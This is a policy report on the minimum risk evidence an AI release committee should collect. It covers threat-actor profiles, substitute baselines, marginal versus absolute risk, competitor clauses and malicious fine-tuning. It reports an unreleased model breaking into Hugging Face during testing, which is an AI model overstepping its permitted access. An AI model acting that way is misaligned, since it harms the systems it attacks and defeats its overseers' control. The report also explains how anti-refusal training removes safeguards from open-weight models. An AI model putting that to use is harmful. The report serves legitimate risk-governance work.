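# The minimum evidence an AI developer's release committee should collect before releasing a capability

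## What a release committee decides and what it is shown

A release committee is a group inside an AI developer that reviews evidence about the risks of a new model or capability and recommends whether to release it, in what form and to whom. Companies give the group different names and different powers. It works from an evidence file, which usually contains test results, estimates of who might misuse the model, and reviews of the protections around it. The job is hard because the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. A model that finds security flaws for a hospital's engineers can also find them for an extortion gang. The committee would nearly always learn something from more testing, but testing takes time and money, so it matters how little evidence is enough for an informed decision.

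### What counts as a release

Releases include more than the launch of a new model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the ChatGPT developer's internal policy on severe risks, applies to every frontier model the company plans to offer externally. It also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only employees use them. And it applies when the company significantly changes how people can use an existing model, for instance by adding a major feature, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or publishing its weights. After such a change, the earlier tests may no longer describe what is being released. For example, a chat assistant poses different risks once it can browse the web and run code.

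The largest difference between forms of release is between hosted access and open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Under hosted access, they stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests to the model. The developer can monitor traffic, block requests, slow or ban accounts, and patch newly found weaknesses. Under open weights, anyone can download them, change them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see that use or recall the copies. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals out.

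The same model therefore needs different evidence depending on how it is released. For hosted access, the committee may give credit for monitoring and bans if tests show that they work. For open weights, it has to judge the model without those protections, so OpenAI's framework calls for testers to fine-tune the model when the company plans to publish the weights. Mistakes are also more serious with open weights because the developer can't correct them after release.

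A release committee usually recommends something between full publication and no release, such as limiting access to vetted users, staging the rollout, delaying the release, or releasing a version without some tool.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's release committee is the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from different departments. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any decisions the group itself has to make.

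The group works from two documents. One, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of automated tests that OpenAI runs on every covered model before deployment. These tests measure proxies, such as how well the model troubleshoots laboratory procedures, and for each test OpenAI sets in advance a score that signals possible danger. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools then available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. After reading the report, the group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might mean experts probing the model by hand or a study in a real laboratory.

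A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, written into a developer's policy, that triggers stronger safeguards or limits on release. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks when told only the goal. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too.

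The threshold is attractive as a policy device because the company settles part of the argument before it has a product to sell. It commits to certain protections if the model can do a certain thing, which leaves the committee to argue about whether the model can do it. But the committee learns little from a comparison with 2021 about what a release adds in 2026, when attackers already have other strong models to choose from. Also, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 written with regulators in mind, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because the company could not show otherwise.

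When a model does cross the threshold, the group reviews the Safeguards Report. The report lists each way severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment, along with the protections against it. It also describes how well those protections work, assesses the remaining risk, and notes any important limits of the information. The group considers the report alongside the model's capability level and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different conditions of release.

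The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may do so without the group; the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Since the group has no veto, most of its influence must come from the evidence it presents to the decision-maker.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 text, describes it as clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, with safeguards sections that generally give no level of assurance. That seems right, since the policy calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without giving a number. Two committees could therefore reach opposite recommendations from the same evidence and both comply with the policy.

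OpenAI's Astra model tested this arrangement in the summer of 2026. On 6 August, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all of the model's agentic uses. By 1 September it had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to get that label. It released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. Even the highest threshold therefore required safeguards but did not prohibit release. OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards.

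Other large developers use the same basic design. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". The companies differ mostly in procedure. Anthropic gives a named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal part in the decision, while OpenAI has a group with a rotating chair. Meta's 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to whether the model would uniquely enable one. All four companies make the final decision internally.

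### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it builds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to Astra and to a separate incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. This is the most useful detail for anyone assembling an evidence file, because it shows how an error in a capability estimate can lead a developer to leave out a safeguard.

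OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 4 December 2026, but its practice has changed in the meantime. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes written safety cases (structured arguments from evidence about risk) before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and the framework for codifying the practice as work in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review each time a model advances from research to employee use, and then to external use. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting determinations, but this wording does not require it to.

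That leaves the 2025 text as the fullest public statement of the committee's powers. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had any Critical model, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. Astra came before that update. OpenAI may well have set a Critical standard for safeguards internally, but the published framework does not contain one.

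A release committee mostly reads measurements made by other people, so it matters who prepares the evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders cannot easily determine which account is correct.

### What the law requires, and what nobody has yet agreed

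Two sets of rules require developers to write some of this down. One is a California statute, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act). The other is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's account of how it meets both.

On that account, each set of rules requires two kinds of documentation. The first is a general framework that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (California) or systemic risks (the EU). The second is a report on the particular model, called a transparency report in California and a Safety and Security Model Report in the EU, which records the results of the risk assessment and the measures taken. The developer must publish the California report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and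 must give the EU report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. OpenAI also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. For models under the EU rules, it commits to updating the report if something materially undermines the justification.

The severity threshold in these documents is much lower than in OpenAI's own policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the first threshold but not the second, so a committee should know which definition its file uses.

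OpenAI describes these duties as largely a matter of having a method, applying it and reporting the outcome. Its account contains no fixed set of measurements that every developer must produce before release, and no regulator, standards body or industry group seems to have adopted one. OpenAI's lobbying is indirect evidence that none exists, since a company would be unlikely to campaign for something it already had. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that in September 2026 the company argued for international standards that could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that around the start of December it was proposing shared capability thresholds.

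Any minimum list therefore has to come from published practice and argument. This report's list has five items: what each kind of attacker could use instead of the model, what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning, how many people it would newly enable to cause harm, how much the safeguards burden attackers and legitimate users, and which rare outcomes could be catastrophic.

### A formula to organise the evidence

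These five items belong together because each supplies part of one quantity, the harm that a release adds to the world. Call each type of person or group that might misuse the model a threat actor, and call the best tool that actor could use without this release the substitute. Then

$$\text{added harm} \;=\; \sum_{a} N_a \cdot \max\!\left(0,\; p_a^{\text{model}} - p_a^{\text{sub}}\right) \cdot L_a \;+\; T$$

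where the sum runs over threat actors $a$.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| $N_a$ | how many actors of type $a$ make an attempt | profiles of threat actors; the count of newly enabled people |
| $p_a^{\text{model}}$ | chance of success with the model as released | human trials; malicious fine-tuning tests, above all for open weights; safeguard tests for hosted access |
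| $p_a^{\text{sub}}$ | chance of success with the best substitute | the comparison with other models, search engines, books and experts |
| $L_a$ | loss per success | threat models and past cases |
| $T$ | expected loss from rare, very large outcomes | the analysis of tail scenarios |

The numbers in this example of the formula are invented. Suppose 100 amateurs attempt something harmful, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 4%. The release adds three expected successes. Multiplying these by the loss per success gives the added harm from amateurs. Now suppose ten professionals would each have a 60% chance of success with their own tools and a 50% chance with the model. They will keep their own tools, so the release adds no harm from them. Without the floor at zero, the formula would subtract one expected success, wrongly counting the release as preventing an attack.

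A release may tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. The committee counts them as a separate group whose chance of success without the model is zero, so 50 newcomers with a 4% chance add two expected successes. The model may also make each success more harmful, in which case a single $L_a$ is not enough and the committee has to compare expected losses with and without the model. The tail term $T$ is separate because a scenario that may never have happened has no sensible average to put in the sum, and the committee has to avoid counting the same scenario in both places. Harm that a model causes without a malicious user, as at Hugging Face, has no threat actor to sum over, so it enters only through $T$, and only if it is large enough.

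The formula covers only harm. It leaves out the benefits of the release and the delays and wrongful refusals that safeguards impose on honest users, so the committee has to weigh those against the result separately.

The formula is a bookkeeping device, and its inputs are uncertain, some of them very uncertain. Nobody has a good count of would-be attackers. If the estimates of $N_a$ and of the rise in success could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be anywhere from a ninth of the stated figure to nine times it. A single total would hide this range. The formula is more useful for identifying which missing number could change the recommendation, and therefore which test to run next.

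## Who might misuse the model and what each could use instead

For each type of attacker, the formula needs the chance of success with the model and the chance with the best substitute. Both depend on the attacker's skills and resources. A model's explanation of a laboratory technique may be useless to someone with no laboratory and already familiar to a working virologist, yet decisive for a student who has the equipment and keeps failing at one step. The evidence file therefore starts with descriptions of attackers, which testers should have before they design any tests.

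### Six attributes of an attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table shows the lowest and highest tiers of each attribute.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | types prompts into existing apps | makes breakthroughs in what models can do |
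| Domain knowledge (expertise in the harmful field, before any help from AI) | none | intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | one person or a cluster of up to four | an institution of 100 or more people |
| Infrastructure | equipment and software that anyone can get | large facilities, such as high-containment laboratories |
| Money | under $1,000 | over $10 million |
| Time | under a day | over six months |

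Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. The time tiers have weaker support because they combine records of how long terrorists planned with records of how long intruders stayed inside computer networks undetected, which Zhang acknowledges are different phases of an attack.

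A profile is a combination of tiers, and Zhang works through two examples. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000, and has been planning for months. The other is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure, moderate funds and a time horizon of less than a week. Both could be called "moderately capable", but they need different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so testers should find out whether the model helps with planning and logistics, and should recruit people with doctoral training as subjects. The criminals know little about their targets, so testers should find out whether the model speeds up research on those targets.

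The tiers can be hard to apply. Zhang puts the researcher in the second technical tier, which is for people who run their own copy of a model, but describes someone who has barely used AI beyond consumer apps and so belongs in the first. The difference matters because a person who can't run an open-weight model can't easily use one as a substitute. Zhang checked the taxonomy against published criteria for good taxonomies, but didn't establish whether two assessors would give the same actor the same tiers. A committee could test this with little effort by having two people fill in each profile separately. It should also add the actor's motive and willingness to risk arrest to each profile. Zhang leaves these out because the taxonomy covers only capacities, but they affect which substitutes an actor would consider.

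Developers' own policies contain much less than this. Zhang read the safety policies of the twelve developers that had published one by April 2026 and copied out every description of an attacker, both for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic, which builds coding models, gives one of the fullest descriptions. Its attacker is a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon's biological and chemical attacker is "a non-subject matter expert". The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish open weights, have disclosed little of this kind, although they are the least able to correct a mistake after release.

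Vague descriptions of attackers make results hard to compare. If one company uses biology undergraduates to represent "low-skilled" attackers and another uses people with no science background, the same model will appear to give different amounts of help, and neither committee will know why.

### When one attacker equips the others

Profiles treat each attacker as working alone, which is often wrong for open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort attackers by what they can do to a model they have downloaded. The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights. It has four tiers:

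- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks and off-the-shelf tools.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's own.

A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The committee therefore can't count an ordinary user's lack of skill as protection when it considers an open-weight release. It has to estimate that user's chance of success with a stripped model.

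Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise to run, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A novice with a laptop can download such a model but cannot run it. However, somebody else could host a copy with its safeguards removed and sell access to it. The file should therefore cover whether ordinary users could reach a hosted copy as well as whether they could run their own.

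### Building the table of substitutes

Once the committee has profiled the attackers, it can list what each could use instead of the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A state may have staff, materials and facilities, while a novice has almost none of these, so the same model fills different gaps for each.

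Five kinds of substitute cover most cases, and each needs the same four measurements.

| Substitute | Task performance | Cost | Skill needed | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and textbooks | success of people who have the internet and a library but no AI | mostly time | enough knowledge to find and judge sources | low until the actor buys materials |
| Existing open-weight models | score of the strongest one without its safeguards | hardware or rented computing | running a model, or finding a hosted copy | low on private machines |
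| Rival hosted models | score with the rival's refusals and monitoring in place | subscription or fees per use | prompting, and getting past refusals | logs, bans and reports to the police |
| Hired experts | their record on comparable work | fees, or a share of the proceeds | finding, judging and managing them | an expert may refuse and inform |
| Criminal tools | success in past cases | purchase price | depends on the tool | undercover police and dishonest sellers |

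Testers should give every substitute the same task, time limit and scoring as the new model. They can do this directly with open-weight models, as OpenAI did when it compared its gpt-oss models with rival ones before release. Rival hosted models are harder to test because their developers change them without notice and may ban the testers. Testers can hardly test hired experts or criminal tools this way, so the committee has to rely on court records, incident reports and investigators who work on such crimes.

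The committee should consider what each alternative costs, because price puts some out of an attacker's reach. According to Zhang, in spring 2026 a consumer subscription to Anthropic's Claude cost $20 a month, output from the open-weight Kimi K2.5 cost $3 per million tokens (word fragments), and one high-end Nvidia chip cost roughly $40,000. An attacker with $500 can therefore rent a strong open model, but can't buy the hardware to run one privately and may leave traces with the rental provider.

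The baseline for an actor $a$ is then the best option within its reach:

$$p_a^{\text{sub}} = \max_{s \in S_a} \; p_{a,s}$$

Here $p_{a,s}$ is the actor's chance of success with substitute $s$, and $S_a$ is the set of substitutes the actor knows about, can afford, can operate and would risk using. Attackers also combine tools, so the set should include each realistic combination as a separate option.

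The next table applies this to one task, breaking into a medium-sized company's network. The figures are invented, and a dash marks an option the actor can't afford.

| Actor | Search | Open-weight model | Rival hosted model | Experts | Criminal tools | New model | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with $500 | 1% | 3% | 2% | – | 2% | 5% | 2 points |
| Lone developer | 10% | 18% | 15% | – | 16% | 24% | 6 points |
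| Criminal group | 25% | 35% | 30% | 45% | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| State team | 60% | 65% | 62% | 85% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

Without the model, a novice's best option is an open-weight model, a gang's is a criminal tool, and a state's is its own staff. The lone developer gains the most from the model, but a committee that considered only amateurs and governments might have left out the row for lone developers.

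A single average baseline would give a badly wrong answer here. For the novice and the state team, the best substitutes average 44% and results with the new model average 37.5%, so the release appears to make attackers less effective. In fact, the novice has gained two points and the state team has ignored the model. Using search as the baseline for everyone overstates the gains. It doubles the novice's gain to four points and gives the state team a ten-point gain, even though no state team would replace its experts with a search engine.

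The committee still shouldn't assume that a state gains nothing. CSIS reports that two researchers, David Allison and Stephen Herzog, argue that AI may help with specialised knowledge in countries that already have nuclear scientists and industry. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A capable team may also work faster or more secretly with the model even if its chance of success stays the same, and the table won't show this unless testers also record time.

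Two related papers offer a way to fill in the rows that testers can't measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) pairs each tier of attacker with a particular target and method, such as an organised gang that attacks small firms with ransomware, and estimates a separate baseline for each pair. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to base such estimates on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, with at least one full review by a specialist. The researchers also tested a reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the supporting reasons. A committee that relies on expert judgement could easily copy that check. Both papers assume a world without significant use of AI, so their figures suit the search-and-textbooks column but not the columns for existing models.

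### Marginal risk in six steps

The last column of the table is a simple application of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what substitutes already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a procedure for open-weight models, which also works for hosted access. One of the paper's examples is software that finds security flaws automatically.

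1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse and the people who might attempt it, in this case lone hackers, small groups and states.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies scan their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure doesn't expose everything.
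4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had used an open model for this. They also doubted that the developer of a hosted model could reliably tell an attacker from a defender, since both make the same requests.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems.
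6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion is out of date now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face and OpenAI has designated one of them Critical for cybersecurity. But because they wrote down their assumptions, a reader can see which ones to recheck. That is a good reason to require written assumptions for every estimate in an evidence file.

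The procedure doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people with little skill make them of anyone they choose, sometimes on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and found few plausible defences. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the procedure's six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't establish on its own that open models add risk.

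Kapoor and colleagues state that the procedure can't make a release decision. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, misses dangers that nobody has thought of, and leaves the analyst to choose a baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists four baselines a developer might use: human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

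The choice of comparison can change the headline result severalfold. Suppose the novice in the table would have a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 3% with the best tool from anyone else, 4% with the company's previous model and 5% with the new one. The company could truthfully report that the new model adds four percentage points, two points or one point, depending on the comparison, or that it falls far short of a human expert.

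Developers compare their models against different baselines. A June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, described their approaches. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model. Microsoft looked at what a model added to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from baselines that include the riskiest models already available, and reports that developers do not consistently specify which they mean.

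Comparing a model with a human shows how capable the model is, but is little help in deciding whether to release it unless an attacker could hire that human. Comparing it with the previous model helps catch sudden jumps in capability, but is a poor measure of added risk because the company is responsible for the previous model too. If that model is dangerous and hosted, the company can withdraw it, so it should not treat the model as something attackers would have anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether a baseline should include the company's own systems or only its competitors'.

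Every file should compare the model with the best substitute each actor has now, to show what this release adds, and with what they could have used at a fixed earlier date, to show how much the danger has grown in total. Both comparisons should use absolute numbers, because the same percentage increase can mean very different amounts of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

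### How long a substitute lags behind

The best current substitute changes quickly, particularly when it is an open-weight model. The relevant measure is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Zhang cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate of six months to a year. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 estimate for cyber tasks is four to seven months.

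The lag matters most when a company is thinking of publishing weights that are ahead of every other open model. If another developer would publish an equally capable model anyway, the release brings the danger forward by the length of the lag. A rough estimate of the extra successes is

$$r \times \Delta p \times \ell$$

where $r$ is the number of attempts a year, $\Delta p$ the rise in the chance of success, and $\ell$ the lag in years. With 300 attempts a year and a rise of three percentage points, a lag of four months gives three extra successes and a lag of a year gives nine. The committee would therefore do well to show its result for several lags.

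Even this calculation is biased toward release, because it assumes that the other developer will publish and that this release won't help it do so sooner. If every company assumes that its rivals will be reckless, each has a reason to be reckless itself, a danger that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes. The lag for a particular dangerous skill may also differ from the lag for general ability. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5 matched or beat closed models at searching and browsing with agents when it was released in January 2026, so there was no lag for that skill.

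When open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, old evidence about substitutes can be misleading. The substitutes that testers measured in January may be weaker than those an attacker can download in June. The release then adds less danger than the January results suggest, but the total danger is greater. Each row of the table therefore needs a date, and if the decision is delayed by a few months, the committee should have the strongest open-weight models tested again.

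### Small increases that add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose novices start with a 1% chance of success, and a committee approves any model that raises their chance by no more than three percentage points over the best substitute. If ten releases in a row each add two points, all ten pass, and the novices' chance rises to 21%. If the committee had measured from the original 1%, it would have rejected the second release, which brought the total increase to four points.

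This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, even if the releases come from different companies and every committee makes its calculations correctly. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, also recognizes the problem and calls it "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be more informative than comparing it with the web. But it rejects using comparisons with a developer's own previous open-weight release to justify the next one, calling that "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

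The arithmetic is sound, but it's hard to show whether total risk has risen, or by how much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that with shifting baselines, total risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

A more basic objection is that marginal risk can be tiny even when a developer is behaving terribly. Suppose three developers each have an independent 90% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 99.9%, and it falls only to 99% if one developer stops. Each developer can therefore correctly claim to add only 0.9 percentage points of risk. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions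 would hold all of them liable.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and objects to making marginal risk a standard concept at all, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. That seems too strong, because without some comparison a committee would count it as a risk when a model repeats what is in any library, and would block releases that make no difference to attackers. But the objections do show that the committee has to track absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total danger from a capability, whatever its source.

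Absolute risk is harder to measure. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. But a committee can track something close to it by keeping a fixed set of tasks and a fixed starting date and recording, at every release, each actor's chance of success with the best tool then available from anyone, including the company itself. It can also set a ceiling on that chance in advance. In the example of the ten releases, a ceiling of 10% would have stopped the fifth, which raised the novices' chance of success from 9% to 11%.

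A fixed starting date has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum argues that it could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. A committee also learns little from it about what a single release adds, as with OpenAI's comparison with 2021. These are reasons to keep the comparison with current substitutes as well. If that comparison shows a small addition but the running total is high, the committee should report both figures to whoever makes the final decision, because the small figure alone would be falsely reassuring.

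### Clauses that let a developer follow its rivals

Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, the policies of at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors, explicitly or by implication.

Anthropic's terms loosened over time. Its 2023 policy allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the 2025 version it would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in 2025 with stricter conditions. It has to confirm rigorously that a rival has released such a system, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not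 meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind allowed itself to adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Anthropic and Meta have issued new policies since then, so a committee should check the current wording.

The case for these clauses follows from the table of substitutes. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model with weaker safeguards, they will probably go there. The strict company's legitimate users then put up with refusals and delays that protect nobody. The company also pays for safeguards that its rival has skipped, and may lose customers to that rival. Williams and colleagues note, however, that no framework gives this as a reason.

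To use such a clause properly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would leave total risk about the same. According to Williams and colleagues, none of the frameworks explains how a developer would do this. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model needed them. A rival's model is harder to assess because many of its safeguards may be invisible from outside, and a company that would save money by relaxing its own safeguards has an incentive to underrate the rival's.

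The argument that a release adds little risk when a rival's model is already dangerous also assumes that attackers know the rival's model is dangerous, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think attackers may well be unaware of the rival model and would probably gain something from using the two together. A would-be attacker might know only the most famous chatbot, and if its developer relaxes the safeguards, that person gets help they would not have found elsewhere. The argument is weaker still for harm that involves no attacker. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people hurt depends on how many use it, and a second model with the same flaw hurts more people.

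If each developer may relax its safeguards to just above the level of the least careful developer, that developer sets the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this down but doesn't prevent it, since "more protective" could mean only slightly more. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowers Google DeepMind's score because it lets comparisons with competitors justify deployment decisions. It also finds that every company it assessed scores below 25% for stating its risk tolerance in terms outsiders can verify. Without such a limit, outsiders can't tell when a company has relaxed its safeguards too far.

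The argument for relaxing safeguards holds up only in narrow conditions. It is strongest when the rival model has open weights and is already well known to attackers, because the company can test the model directly and nobody can withdraw it. The EU's Code of Practice appears to allow comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its weights from theft, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the same applies to safeguards against misuse. A rival's hosted model is a much weaker justification, because its developer might fix the problem the following week. A committee that relaxes a safeguard on those grounds should record which rows of the table justify the change and set a date on which the safeguard returns unless someone makes the case again.

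## What the model can do after malicious fine-tuning

To compare a new model with its substitutes, the committee needs each attacker's chance of success with the model. Testers can't measure this on an open-weight model as shipped, because attackers can change it first. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, on questions that call for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model as shipped scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

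In malicious fine-tuning (MFT), a developer trains a copy of its own model to remove its refusals or raise its harmful capability, then measures what the copy can do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) introduced the method for the gpt-oss release in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They observed that developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates don't measure what the model can do after a determined attacker has trained it to stop refusing.

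The error probably grows with model scale. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards widens with scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a danger that malicious fine-tuning doesn't measure.

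MFT is one form of elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do in a test. An MFT test shows what one team achieved with one budget, and a better team might achieve more. The committee should therefore read the result as a lower bound, although it is usually much closer to the true ceiling than the result of testing the shipped model. Wallace and colleagues overstate what these tests show when they call their results "worst-case" estimates, as do Tse and colleagues when they write that tests of this kind give tighter upper bounds than ordinary ones.

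### Removing refusals and adding skill

Wallace and colleagues separate two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training teaches the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. It is common, and people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Domain-specific capability training tries to make the model better at the harmful task itself, which takes more money, more expertise and suitable data. A company may also raise a model's harmful ability without malice, by training it to be better at security work or general science.

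The evidence file should give a score for each stage. If $S_0$ is the score of the model as shipped, $S_1$ the score once its refusals are gone, and $S_2$ the score after domain training as well, then

$$S_2 - S_0 = (S_1 - S_0) + (S_2 - S_1)$$

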